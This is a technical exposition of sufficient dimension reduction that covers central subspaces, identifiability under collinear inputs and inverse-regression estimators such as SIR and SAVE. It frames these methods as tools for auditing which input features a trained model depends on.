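# Statistical guarantees for recovering the input subspace a model depends on

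## What it means for a model to depend on a subspace of its inputs

Sufficient dimension reduction is a branch of statistics that develops methods for finding a few linear combinations of many input variables that together contain all the information the inputs have about a response. It grew out of regression analysis, where a statistician with ten or more predictors could plot the response against only one or two of them at a time and wanted to know which plot to draw. The same problem arises with a trained machine-learning model, which may take in thousands of inputs but use only a handful of combinations of them. A method guaranteed to recover those combinations would identify which features can affect the model's output.

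A model with three inputs is enough to show the idea. Let its output be

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂)².

At the input (1, 2, 5), the output is 9. It stays at 9 if x₃ changes from 5 to −40, or if x₁ rises by one and x₂ falls by one, which gives (2, 1, 5). Raising x₁ alone by one gives 16. The output depends on x₁ and x₂ but not on x₃, and equal and opposite changes to x₁ and x₂ cancel. Geometrically, the output is constant along the directions (0, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0) and every combination of the two, so it depends only on how far the input lies along (1, 1, 0). The line spanned by (1, 1, 0) captures this cancellation, which a list of the features in use (x₁ and x₂) would miss.

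### The subspace and how to measure it

Four numbers recur throughout the subject: the number of inputs p, the dimension r of the relevant subspace, the number of samples n, and the number s of inputs with nonzero weight. In the example, p = 3, r = 1 and s = 2.

Li (1991), in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, wrote the general model as

y = h(b₁ᵀx, …, bᵣᵀx, ε),

where x is the vector of inputs, the b's are fixed weight vectors, ε is noise independent of x, and h is a function about which Li assumed nothing. This is a multi-index model: the response depends on the input only through r linear combinations. Setting r = p makes the assumption empty, so all its content lies in r being small. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, use a version that concerns only the average response, E[y | x] = g(Bᵀx). Here B is the p × r matrix with the b's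 as columns, and g is the link function, which maps the r combinations to the response. In the example B is the single column (1, 1, 0) and g(t) = t².

Many subspaces can do the job of B, since adding a useless direction does no harm. The definition therefore has to pick out the smallest. Glaws, Constantine and Cook (2017), in *Inverse regression for ridge recovery*, start from any B that satisfies

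y ⫫ x | Bᵀx,

which means that once one knows Bᵀx, the rest of x adds nothing about y. The central subspace is the intersection of the column spaces of all such B, provided the intersection itself has the property (it does whenever the inputs range over a convex region, and can fail to otherwise). Its dimension r is the structural dimension.

Often only the average response is of interest. For this case, Cook and Li (2002), in *Dimension Reduction for Conditional Mean in Regression*, defined the central mean subspace in the same way as the central subspace, but required only that E[y | x] = E[y | Bᵀx]. It always lies inside the central subspace and may be smaller. If the example includes noise, so that y = (x₁ + x₂)² + x₃ε with ε averaging zero, then x₃ affects the spread of y but not its average. The central mean subspace is still the line through (1, 1, 0), while the central subspace is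 a plane that also contains (0, 0, 1). Nagler, Claeskens and Gijbels (2025), in *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models*, work through a general case of this kind. They also restate the result that the central mean subspaces of suitably transformed responses (y, y², and so on) together span the central subspace. In the example, x₃ affects the average of y², so an investigator can find it by studying that average as well.

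The subspace is the target because data cannot identify anything finer. For example, a model can compute f(x) = x₁² − x₂² by subtracting the squares of x₁ and x₂ or by multiplying x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂. The two descriptions agree on every input, so no sample or set of queries can distinguish them. In general, for any invertible r × r matrix A, replacing B with BA and g(t) with g((Aᵀ)⁻¹t) gives the same function. Li concluded that, without further assumptions about the link, one can identify the space but not the individual vectors. R. Dennis Cook's *Fisher Lecture* (2007) makes the same point for linear reductions in general. This ambiguity is a reason not to interpret any single estimated direction when r is above one.

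What all bases of a subspace share is the projection matrix P = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ. For (x₁ + x₂)² its rows are (½, ½, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The zero row belongs to x₃, and in general feature i has no part in the subspace exactly when row i of P is zero. The subspace distance compares an estimate with the truth through these matrices:

dist = ‖P − P̂‖₂,

the largest factor by which P − P̂ stretches any vector. For two subspaces of equal dimension it is the sine of the largest angle between them. (Other formulas are in use; *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* (2023) rotates one basis to match the other as well as possible, and this is equivalent to the sine distance.) If an estimator returns the direction (1, 1, 0.1) in place of (1, 1, 0), the distance is about 0.07.

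The structural dimension and the central subspace do not measure how strongly the output depends on each direction. The function x₁ + 0.001 sin x₃ has structural dimension 2, and its central subspace contains both the x₁ and x₃ directions, although the output barely changes with x₃.

### Two choices of response

In these definitions, y can be a label, such as whether a patient died within five years, or the output of a trained model. The central subspace describes which features predict the label in the first case and which features the model uses in the second. These features can differ, and auditors usually want to know which ones the model uses.

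In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out body mass index (BMI). They then used two versions of Shapley values, a scoring rule from game theory, to divide credit for the model's predictions among the features. One version breaks the correlations between features before computing the model's output, and it gave BMI no credit. The other fills in unknown features from the known ones according to their correlations, and it gave BMI some credit because BMI correlates with features the model does use. The second result is wrong as an account of the model, but it may be a better guide to the data. In a simulated drug response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes, the version that follows correlations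 recovered more of the true genes.

A model can also rely on the wrong features among those it has. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varies how well a feature predicts the label independently of how available the feature is to the model. In these experiments, deep nonlinear networks departed from the statistically best classifier and could rely more on an easily available feature than on a more predictive one. Even an exact estimate of the label's central subspace would not have revealed this reliance.

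Sufficient dimension reduction was developed for noisy labels, but a trained model usually returns the same output each time it receives the same input. (If a model samples its output at random, its output probabilities can be used as the response.) Glaws and colleagues proved that the theory still applies without noise. For y = f(x), the condition y ⫫ x | Bᵀx holds if and only if f(x) = g(Bᵀx) for some g. In that case, f(x + w) = f(x) for every w orthogonal to the columns of B, so the model ignores those directions in the ordinary sense. The central subspace and the central mean subspace also coincide, because a response without noise equals its conditional mean given x.

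The central subspace still depends on the distribution of the inputs. Glaws and colleagues describe a function that equals (aᵀx)² when all inputs are positive and (bᵀx)² otherwise. Its central subspace is the line through a if the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, but the plane through a and b if they are Gaussian. So a claim that a model ignores b applies to a particular distribution of inputs, and an audit on the uniform distribution would miss a rule that takes effect only on the Gaussian one.

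### What the investigator can see

How much an investigator can learn depends on the form of access. With a fixed sample, the investigator holds n pairs of inputs and responses and cannot ask for more. With query access, the investigator chooses any input and sees the output, and so can change one feature while holding the others still. The fullest access covers gradients and weights. By the chain rule the gradient of a multi-index model is

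∇f(x) = B ∇g(Bᵀx),

so every gradient lies in the relevant subspace. In the opening example it is 2(x₁ + x₂) · (1, 1, 0), and a single gradient at almost any point hands over the relevant direction. It does not show that there is no other direction; for that one needs to know already that r = 1.

Some questions about a model can't be answered from a fixed sample. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) scores features from the data and recorded predictions when nobody can query the model. Its explanations can be true only to the data, because explanations true to the model require outputs on inputs that the sample does not contain.

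Writers on AI audits classify access slightly differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses "black-box" for querying a model and observing its outputs, "grey-box" for limited access to internals, and "white-box" for full access, including activations and gradients. Query access is therefore black-box access, and a fixed sample provides less than that. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside parties often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

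Deeper access to a model does not always improve an audit much. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit while varying the depth of access, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. Queries and compute mattered more than access for estimating how far a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to a single hidden layer gave most of the benefit. These results are success rates on models of known behavior, and none of the tasks was to establish that a model ignores a feature, so they provide little evidence about what anyone could guarantee for a new model.

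### Kinds of guarantee, and why "ignores" is the harder claim

The weakest guarantee in common use is consistency, which means that the estimated subspace converges to the true one as the sample size n grows. Consistency alone doesn't bound the error for a given n. Li proved consistency for sliced inverse regression, which averages inputs with similar responses, and showed that the error shrinks like 1/√n under a condition on the input distribution.

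A finite-sample error bound guarantees that, with n samples, the distance between the estimated and true subspaces is at most δ with a stated probability. Bruna and Hsu report that under general conditions a number of samples of order pr/δ² should suffice, where p is the number of inputs and r is the dimension of the subspace. With p = 1,000, r = 2 and δ = 0.1, this is 200,000 samples times an unspecified constant. Their method compares a fine grid of candidate subspaces one by one, which is generally too slow to run.

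Neither is yet a statement about outputs. A certificate is a bound, with stated confidence and assumptions, on how much or how often a feature changes the output. An example would be: with 95 percent confidence, redrawing x₃ at random changes the output on at most 1 percent of inputs from this distribution. To get from an error bound to a certificate one has to assume something about the link. Suppose B has orthonormal columns and g changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then shifting feature i by t changes the output by at most

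L · |t| · (‖P̂eᵢ‖ + δ),

where P̂eᵢ is column i of the estimated projection matrix. For the estimate (1, 1, 0.1), with δ = 0.07, the bound for x₃ is about 0.14 · L · |t|. Without a value for L it is no bound at all, and a neural network can be very steep in places.

If ‖P̂eᵢ‖ exceeds δ, the true subspace must involve feature i, but if it falls below δ, the true value may be zero or small, and the estimate cannot show which. This asymmetry recurs throughout the subject. Glaws and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in practice because eigenvalues that should be zero are never exactly zero in a finite sample, so sampling noise and a weak real effect look alike.

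To show by queries that a noise-free model relies on feature i, one needs two inputs that differ only in feature i and produce different outputs. *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026) calls an input in such a pair a witness. In the opening example, the inputs (1, 2, 5) and (2, 2, 5), with outputs 9 and 16, show that the model relies on x₁, with no assumption about the rest of the function. They show only that x₁ matters somewhere, and a witness may be an input that never occurs in practice.

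Two points that differ only in x₁ and give equal outputs don't prove that the model ignores x₁. The points (1, 0, 5) and (−1, 0, 5) both give 1, yet the model relies on x₁. The model ignores x₁ only if every such pair gives equal outputs, and no finite list can cover every pair. *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2018) gives algorithms that test whether a function of yes-or-no inputs depends on at most s of them. They reject only when they have found s + 1 non-overlapping groups of inputs and, for each group, a pair of points proving that the function depends on it. A rejection therefore comes with proof that the function depends on more than s inputs, but an acceptance doesn't prove that it depends on at most s.

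More queries do not necessarily remove the difficulty. A model might return (x₁ + x₂)², plus 1 when x₃ lies between 7.300 and 7.301. Any set of queries that misses that interval is consistent with a model that ignores x₃. These two models rarely differ, but *Is your function low-dimensional?* (De, Mossel and Neeman, 2018) shows that large differences can also go undetected. It calls a function a linear junta if the projection of its input onto a low-dimensional subspace fully determines its output. Without some limit on how irregular the function may be, no finite number of queries can distinguish a linear junta from a function that is far from every linear junta, even with p = 2 and r = 1. Limiting the size of the boundary between the function's two output values makes the test possible, with a number of queries that does not grow with p. Access to the weights can sometimes avoid the problem.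 If every weight on x₃ in a network's first layer is zero, and x₃ enters nowhere else, the network ignores x₃ at every input.

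## When correlated inputs hide which feature a model uses

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every row of the available data, as can happen when a table records one quantity under two names. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ then give the same output on every row, as do (x₁ + x₂)/2 and 5x₁ − 4x₂. More rows in which x₁ = x₂ can't show which of these formulas produced the outputs.

In this case there is no central subspace. A subspace is sufficient if the projection of the input onto it carries all the input's information about the response. The lines through (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both sufficient, because either x₁ or x₂ alone determines the output. A central subspace would have to lie in both lines, but they meet only at zero, and the zero subspace is not sufficient because projecting onto it discards the whole input.

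The same ambiguity arises whenever some combination uᵀx equals a constant c on all the data. *Fusing Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Neural Networks* (2021) shows that since uᵀx − c is zero, g(bᵀx) equals g((b + u)ᵀx − c), so b and b + u fit the data equally well. They span different subspaces unless u lies in the span of b. Duplicated inputs are the case u = (1, −1), c = 0.

Proportions are another case, because they always add up to one. Park, Park and Ahn (2025), in *Geometry-preserving and interpretable dimension reduction of compositional data*, study microbiome data in which each input is the share of one type of microbe in a sample. Any one share can be computed from the others, so each is dispensable on its own, and the intersection of all sufficient subspaces is again zero. To address this, they allow only reductions that pool the original shares into fewer shares. The subspaces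 of all such reductions contain the direction (1, …, 1), and under mild conditions a smallest one exists.

The duplicate can also be a different kind of input. Soale (2026), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Multimodal Predictor Objects*, considers models that take a list of numbers together with an object z, such as an image. If z = x₂ and y = x₁ + z + ε, then once z is known, the direction (1, 0) is enough to predict y. So is (1, 1), since x₁ = (x₁ + x₂) − z. The lines spanned by these two directions again share only zero, so there is no unique smallest subspace for the numerical inputs.

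### When a unique answer exists

According to Bruna and Hsu, the central mean subspace exists if the support of the inputs, meaning the region they range over, is open and convex. In an open region, a small enough step in any direction from a possible input leads to another possible input. In a convex region, the straight segment between any two possible inputs stays inside. Convexity alone is not enough, because flat sets with no interior, such as the line x₁ = x₂ and the set of proportions that add up to one, are also convex. Nagler and colleagues nevertheless list convexity alone as sufficient for the central subspace, and note that the subspace is unique whenever it exists.

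A disc around zero is a simple example of why openness matters. If the output f on the disc is a function of x₁ alone and also a function of x₂ alone, it must be constant. For any point (a, b) in the disc, replacing b with 0 doesn't change the output, because it depends only on x₁. Replacing a with 0 then doesn't change it either, because it depends only on x₂. So f(a, b) = f(0, 0) everywhere on the disc, and neither input is needed to determine the output.

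Portier and Delyon (2011), in *Test function*, prove the general version for a ball in p dimensions. They project a point alternately onto two sufficient subspaces. No projection changes the output or takes the point out of the ball. The sequence converges to the point's projection onto the intersection of the two subspaces, so the output depends only on that projection. (They first average the function over small neighborhoods, because the two descriptions may disagree on a set of probability zero.) The argument fails for data on the line x₁ = x₂ because the first projection sends (1, 1) to (1, 0), which is off the line, and the formulas x₁ and x₂ disagree there.

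Convexity connects the balls to each other. Let the inputs fill two discs of radius one, centered at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and let y be 1 on the first disc and −1 on the second. The inputs vary in every direction around every interior point, but y equals both the sign of x₁ and the sign of x₂. Each axis is sufficient on its own, so again there is no central subspace. The same problem can arise when two classes differ in several features at once.

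This can't happen when the support is convex. If two inputs have the same projection onto the intersection, so does every point on the segment between them. The output stays the same along a chain of overlapping balls covering the segment, so it is the same at both ends. Park and colleagues use a weaker condition, which requires a "stairway" of possible inputs between the two points, with each step keeping one of the two projections fixed. Some disconnected supports meet this condition, but the two discs don't, because no point in one shares a coordinate with any point in the other.

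The discs are also a counterexample to a theorem by Portier and Delyon, which requires only that the boundary of the support have zero volume, not that the support be convex. Their proof shows that the output on each ball is a function of the shared projection, but not that this function is the same on every ball.

Nagler and colleagues think nonexistence matters little in practice, since some sufficient subspace always exists and finding one is most important. That is reasonable for prediction, where x₁ and its duplicate do equally well, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to say which of the two the model uses.

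### Correlation just short of perfect

Let x₁ and x₂ be Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.99. Their support is the whole plane, which is open and convex, so the central subspace exists and is unique. Estimating it from noisy labels is another matter. Once x₁ is known, the best prediction of x₂ is 0.99x₁, and the variance left over is

1 − 0.99² = 0.0199,

or about 2 percent. In a linear regression of y on both inputs, only this leftover part of x₂ helps to determine its coefficient. The variance of the estimated coefficient is about σ²/(0.0199n), where σ² is the variance of the noise, compared with σ²/n for uncorrelated inputs. That is fifty times as large. With n = 1,000 and σ = 1, the standard error rises from 0.03 to 0.22, and bringing it back down takes 50,000 samples.

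The sum of the two coefficients keeps a standard error of about 0.03. We can therefore estimate the effect of x₁ and x₂ rising together precisely, but the data contain little information about the effect of their moving apart. If the true coefficients are (1, 0), an estimate of (1.2, −0.2) would not be unusual. It predicts almost as well as the true coefficients, but it gives weight to x₂, which has no effect, and its subspace distance from the true line is 0.16.

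When the response is the output of a trained model, there may be no noise, and a few rows would then show which inputs a linear model uses, but they might not for a nonlinear model. The difference x₁ − x₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so a gap of 1 between the two inputs is seven standard deviations and occurs once or twice in a trillion draws. A sample of ordinary size contains no information about how the model behaves at such a gap, unless one assumes that its behavior near the diagonal x₁ = x₂ continues further out.

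Some estimators handle near-collinearity much better than others. *Fusing Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Neural Networks* reports a simulation with ten inputs in which x₁ equals −0.5(x₂ + x₃) plus a disturbance with standard deviation 0.001. The response is x₄² plus noise, so the first three inputs are irrelevant. In 100 samples of 100 observations each, two of the three methods tested found the x₄ direction fairly well, with average errors of 0.164 for the conditional variance estimator and 0.101 for a neural-network method. The third, minimum average variance estimation (MAVE), which fits the link function locally while it searches for the subspace, had an average error of 0.917 and a median of 0.999, where 1 means the estimate is perpendicular to the true direction.

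MAVE mostly returned the near-constant combination. One of its estimates put weights of about 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 on the three irrelevant inputs and −0.1 on x₄. An auditor reading those weights would have named the wrong features. The paper explains that when uᵀx is constant, b + αu is a valid reduction for every number α, and for large α the useless direction u dominates the useful direction b. It conjectures that the numerical implementation is at fault, not the method itself.

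In the same paper's house-price example, one estimated direction has weights of 0.577 on living area, −0.577 on above-ground area and −0.577 on basement area, and almost no weight on any other feature. But living area is the sum of the other two areas, so this combination is zero for every house. It therefore can't explain any difference in price on these data, and its large weights are not a sign of importance.

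### Three claims about one feature

"The model uses x₂" can mean that the model's formula contains x₂, that rows of the data with different values of x₂ tend to have different outputs, or that the output varies when x₂ changes and every other input is held fixed. The table shows whether each claim holds for four models, on data where x₁ = x₂ and x₃ is independent of both.

| Model | Formula contains x₂ | Output varies with x₂ on the data | Output varies when x₂ changes alone |
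|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | no | yes | no |
| x₂ | yes | yes | yes |
| x₃ + x₁ − x₂ | yes | no | yes |
| x₃ + 0 · x₂ | yes | no | no |

If changing x₂ alone changes the output, the formula must contain x₂. This is the only implication among the three claims that always holds, so reading the formula can rule a feature out but can't establish that it has any effect. Whether the output varies with x₂ across the data doesn't determine whether the formula contains x₂ or whether changing x₂ alone changes the output. This is how body mass index could receive credit in the mortality model of Chen and colleagues without being an input to it.

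An example from Soale shows how the list of recorded features can change which ones appear to matter. Let z = x₂ + η and y = x₁ + z + ε, with x₁, x₂ and the two noise terms η and ε all independent. If z is among the inputs, x₂ adds nothing, but if z is missing, the central subspace for x₁ and x₂ is the line through (1, 1), and x₂ matters as much as x₁. An auditor whose sample lacks one of the model's inputs could similarly attribute the model's output to a feature the model never receives.

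The opposite error, missing a feature the model uses, doesn't require correlated inputs. In another of Soale's examples, the response is 1 when two coin flips differ and 0 when they match. Each coin on its own is independent of the response, so a screen that compares the output with one feature at a time would miss both, even though turning over just one coin always changes the output.

The central subspace, where it exists, corresponds to the third claim. For a noise-free model on an open, convex support, feature i has a zero row in the projection matrix exactly when changing that feature alone, within the support, does not change the output (except on inputs of probability zero). The subspace gives no information about changes that lead outside the support.

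### Changing one feature while holding the others still

An auditor with query access can test inputs that break the correlation in the data. If x₁ = x₂ in every row, the auditor can still submit (1, 2). The model f = x₁ returns 1 and f = x₂ returns 2, so this query distinguishes two models that give identical outputs on every row of the data. The auditor can also draw both inputs independently from an interval. The support, excluding its edges, is then an open square, and a central subspace exists for the new distribution even though none exists for the original data.

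The usual objection is that such inputs are unrealistic, and the house-price data show that it has force. Take any model of house prices and add to it

1,000 × (living area − above-ground area − basement area).

Every prediction for a real house stays the same. But if a query raises living area by one square foot and holds the other two areas fixed, the predicted price now changes by an extra 1,000. That factor is arbitrary and could have been a million, or negative. The query describes the formula accurately, but it doesn't show how the model treats houses, because no house can have more living area without having more above ground or in the basement.

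When inputs are proportions, one feature can't change alone because the total must remain one. Park and colleagues therefore interpret their reductions in terms of pairs of features, with one proportion rising and the other falling by the same amount. If two microbes have identical weights in a sufficient reduction, shifting some proportion from one to the other doesn't change the prediction.

How much the objection matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. For finding out what the model computes, (1, 2) is as good an input as any, and two different outputs prove that the formula relies on the feature. An auditor who wants to know how the model will behave in use should consider the inputs it will receive there, which may differ from those in the sample. Living area will always be the sum of its parts, because it is defined that way, but two sensors that agreed throughout the training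 period may disagree when one of them fails. Inputs with x₁ ≠ x₂ look unrealistic beside the old data, but they are the only ones on which f = x₁ and f = x₂ give different outputs.

An audit restricted to realistic changes can miss features that the model uses. Suppose it redraws x₂ only from values that are plausible given the other inputs. At correlation 0.99, this changes the output of f = x₂ by a mean square of 0.04, compared with 2 if x₂ is redrawn without regard to x₁. When x₁ = x₂ exactly, the redraw always returns the same x₂, so the output never changes. Redrawing x₁ in the same way has no effect either. The audit would then rule out both features for the same reason that the two axes intersect only at zero, even though the features entirely determine the output. Moving x₁ and x₂ together avoids this error and stays within the data, but the finding then applies to the pair and doesn't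 show which of the two the model uses.

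## How inverse regression estimates the subspace

Suppose that a central subspace exists. Inverse regression estimates it from a fixed sample of inputs and responses by studying how the inputs depend on the response. Since the response is a single number, this only requires averaging the inputs over samples with similar responses. Estimating the response as a function of all p inputs and then looking for directions in which it is flat would require an amount of data that grows exponentially with p.

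### Sliced inverse regression

The method that Li introduced in 1991, sliced inverse regression (SIR), has six steps.

1. Standardize the inputs: subtract their mean and multiply by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix. The new inputs z have mean zero and variance one, and are uncorrelated.
2. Sort the samples by response.
3. Cut the sorted list into H slices. The version that Lin, Zhao and Liu (2015), in *On consistency and sparsity for sliced inverse regression in high dimensions*, analyze uses slices of equal size. If the response is a category, each category is a slice.
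4. Average z within each slice to get the slice means m₁, …, m_H.
5. Form the matrix M = Σₕ wₕ mₕmₕᵀ, where wₕ is the share of samples in slice h, and take the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
6. Multiply these eigenvectors by Σ^(−1/2) to return to the original inputs.

Step 5 is a principal component analysis of the slice means. *Testing predictor contributions in sufficient dimension reduction* (Cook, 2004) derives the same subspace from least squares. Among all r-dimensional subspaces, SIR finds the one in which a single point per slice best approximates the inputs.

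Suppose a model has three independent standard Gaussian inputs and output y = x₁ + x₂, and the data are cut into two slices at y = 0. With unlimited data, the slice means are (0.56, 0.56, 0) and (−0.56, −0.56, 0). The only nonzero eigenvalue of M is 2/π, or about 0.64, and its eigenvector points along (1, 1, 0), which spans the central subspace.

The last step matters when inputs are correlated. Let x₁ and x₂ be Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.6, and let y = x₁. Samples with a large y have a large x₁ and tend to have a large x₂, so the averages of the raw inputs lie along (1, 0.6). Steps 1 and 6 together multiply this direction by Σ⁻¹, which turns it into (1, 0). Correlation between Gaussian inputs makes the estimate noisier, but the weight SIR gives to x₂ still approaches zero as the sample grows.

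### Why the slice means lie in the central subspace

Let P be the projection onto the central subspace of the standardized inputs. Then

E[z | y] = E[ E[z | Pz, y] | y ] = E[ E[z | Pz] | y ] = E[Pz | y].

The first equality holds because the average can be taken in two stages. The second holds because, by the definition of the central subspace, y carries no further information about z once Pz is known. The third requires the linearity condition, under which the expected input, given its projection on the central subspace, is a linear function of that projection. Since Pz always lies in the central subspace, so does its average over any slice.

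If the inputs are standardized and E[z | Pz] is linear in Pz, then it equals Pz. *Peter Hall's work on high-dimensional data and classification* (Samworth, 2016) gives the argument for r = 1. Let b be a unit vector that spans the central subspace, and suppose that for every vector a, the mean of aᵀz given bᵀz = t has the form αt + β. Then β = 0 because aᵀz has mean zero, and α = aᵀb because the inputs are uncorrelated with variance one. Therefore E[z | bᵀz = t] = tb.

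The derivation does not depend on the link function. Portier and Delyon point out that the same reasoning shows E[zψ(y)] lies in the central subspace for any function ψ of the response. SIR uses functions that equal 1 on one slice and 0 elsewhere. Choosing ψ(y) = y gives ordinary linear regression, which can therefore find the right direction when r = 1 even if the link is far from linear. According to Bruna and Hsu, it finds this direction for Gaussian inputs whenever the average slope of the link is not zero, as with any strictly increasing link.

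The linearity condition concerns only the inputs. It holds for Gaussian inputs and, more generally, for any elliptical distribution, meaning one whose density is constant on ellipsoids around the mean. If it holds for every direction, the standardized inputs must have a spherical distribution, which looks the same after any rotation. SIR needs the condition only for the central subspace. Portier and Delyon note that it holds there if reversing the part of z perpendicular to the subspace leaves the distribution of z unchanged.

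Independent inputs do not always satisfy the condition. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let y = 2x₁ + x₂. Half the time, y is between −1 and 1. The average of x₂ given y is then zero, so those slice means lie on the x₁ axis. When y is close to its maximum of 3, both inputs are close to 1, and the slice mean is close to (1, 1). The slice means therefore don't lie on one line, even though the central subspace is the line through (2, 1). With very fine slices, the eigenvalues of M are 1 and 1/16. The leading eigenvector is correct, but an investigator who didn't know that r = 1 would find evidence of a second direction, and more data would strengthen that evidence.

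Cook notes that because the condition doesn't involve the response, an investigator can transform or reweight the inputs, or design the experiment, to make it hold. With query access, one can draw Gaussian inputs. Portier and Delyon observe that with a fixed sample, one can't check the condition directly because it refers to the unknown subspace.

### Dependencies that the slice means miss

The linearity condition keeps the slice means inside the central subspace but doesn't ensure that they span it. Let x₁ be standard Gaussian and y = x₁². A slice of responses near 4 contains equally many inputs near 2 and −2, so x₁ averages zero there. The same is true in every slice, and any other independent inputs also average zero. M is then the zero matrix, even though x₁ determines the response. SIR fails on (x₁ + x₂)² for the same reason.

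Finer slices can't help, because Portier and Delyon show that if the link and the input distribution are both symmetric in one coordinate, then E[z₁ψ(y)] = E[−z₁ψ(y)] = 0 for every function ψ. The failure depends on where the inputs are centered. If y = (x₁ − 1)², responses near 1 come from values of x₁ near 0 and near 2. Values near 0 are more common, so the slice mean is 0.24 rather than 0, and SIR recovers the direction.

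The coverage condition assumes that the slice means span the whole central subspace, which rules out such failures. It requires more slices than the subspace has dimensions, because the weighted slice means sum to zero and so H of them can span at most H − 1 dimensions. A classifier with only yes/no outputs gives two slices, so SIR can find at most one direction, even if the classifier uses more. An auditor who can also see the classifier's score avoids this limit.

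If SIR gives a feature nonzero weight in the limit of large samples, the linearity condition is enough to conclude that the model uses that feature. Concluding that the model does not use a feature with zero weight also requires the coverage condition, which depends on the unknown link. An investigator who knows the input distribution can therefore justify the first conclusion but not necessarily the second.

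### Using the spread within each slice

When y = x₁², the inputs in the slice near y = 4 have an average x₁ of zero, but the variance of x₁ there is 4, compared with 1 in the whole sample. Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE) looks for such changes. Its first three steps are those of SIR. It then computes the covariance matrix Vₕ of z in each slice and takes the leading eigenvectors of

Σₕ wₕ (I − Vₕ)².

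In directions that don't affect the response, the variance within each slice should be 1, the same as overall, so I − Vₕ should vanish there.

This also works for some functions that depend on combinations of features. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard Gaussians and let y = sign(x₁x₂), which is 1 when the two inputs have the same sign and −1 otherwise. Each input averages zero in both slices, so SIR finds nothing. Each input also has variance 1 in both slices. But in the slice y = 1 the product x₁x₂ is always positive, and its average is

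E|x₁| · E|x₂| = √(2/π) · √(2/π) = 2/π ≈ 0.64.

In the other slice, the covariance of x₁ and x₂ is −2/π. The covariance matrices of the two slices have ones on the diagonal and 2/π or −2/π off it. Subtracting each matrix from the identity and squaring the result gives (2/π)² times the identity, so the SAVE matrix has two eigenvalues of about 0.41, and its eigenvectors span the plane of x₁ and x₂.

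SAVE finds every direction that SIR finds. In any direction, the overall variance of 1 is the average variance within slices plus the variance of the slice means. If the slice means differ along a direction, the average variance within slices is less than 1 in that direction, so I − Vₕ can't be zero in every slice.

The price is a second assumption about the inputs. Besides linearity, SAVE needs the variance of z, given its projection Pz, to be constant and equal to I − P. Then the covariance within a slice is (I − P) + PVₕP, so

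I − Vₕ = P(I − Vₕ)P,

which acts only within the central subspace. Portier and Delyon prove that a spherical distribution that meets this condition for even one subspace must be Gaussian. They also show how to weaken it: the variance outside the central subspace may change with Pz, provided that it is the same in all outside directions. Every spherical distribution satisfies this. The outside directions then share a single eigenvalue of the matrix E[zzᵀψ(y)], and one looks for the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues differ from it.

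Principal Hessian directions avoid slicing. For standard Gaussian inputs, this method averages y(xxᵀ − I) over the sample and takes the r eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. Bruna and Hsu explain it with Stein's lemma, a formula for integrating by parts against a Gaussian density, which gives

E[y(xxᵀ − I)] = E[∇²f(x)] = B E[∇²g] Bᵀ,

where f is the average response given the input, ∇² denotes the matrix of second derivatives, and B has orthonormal columns. The method thus estimates the average curvature of f without computing a derivative. It is exhaustive, meaning that it recovers every relevant direction, if the r × r matrix E[∇²g] is invertible. Since it uses only the average response, its target is the central mean subspace.

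Bruna and Hsu describe a class of models for which the method is always exhaustive. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when the projection of its input onto an r-dimensional subspace lies in a bounded convex region symmetric about zero, and 0 otherwise. Restricting a Gaussian to such a region reduces its variance in every relevant direction and leaves it at 1 in the others. The matrix is therefore negative in exactly the relevant directions. SIR would find none of these directions because, by symmetry, both slice means are zero.

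For a linear function, however, the curvature is zero, so principal Hessian directions cannot recover the direction. The link x₁³ − 3x₁ has zero average slope and zero average curvature under a Gaussian, so linear regression and principal Hessian directions both fail. SIR still works with only two slices, because inputs with a positive response have an average x₁ of −0.44.

Directional regression, which Li and Wang introduced in *On directional regression for dimension reduction* (2007), combines the information in the means and variances. It compares two slices at a time. Let A be the average of (z − z̃)(z − z̃)ᵀ for z in one slice and z̃ in another (or in the same one). In a direction that doesn't affect the response, A equals 2, so the method averages (2I − A)² over all pairs of slices and takes the leading eigenvectors. Expanding A shows how the two kinds of information enter:

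2I − A = (I − V) + (I − Ṽ) − (m − m̃)(m − m̃)ᵀ,

where m, V and m̃, Ṽ are the means and covariance matrices of the two slices. The paper shows that under mild conditions the method is exhaustive and its error shrinks like 1/√n. As Portier and Delyon restate the condition for exhaustiveness, for every direction in the central subspace, either the mean or the mean square of the input along it must change with the response. Some links change neither, and their directions can take far more data to find.

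### Comparing pairs with similar responses

Contour regression starts from pairs of samples. If two inputs give nearly the same response, the difference between them probably lies mostly along directions that don't affect the response. *Contour regression* (Li, Zha and Chiaromonte, 2005) standardizes the inputs, keeps only the pairs whose responses differ by at most a threshold c, and averages (z − z̃)(z − z̃)ᵀ over those pairs, where z and z̃ are the two standardized inputs. Here the relevant directions are the eigenvectors with the r smallest eigenvalues. In simulations, keeping the 5 to 15 percent of pairs with the most similar responses worked well.

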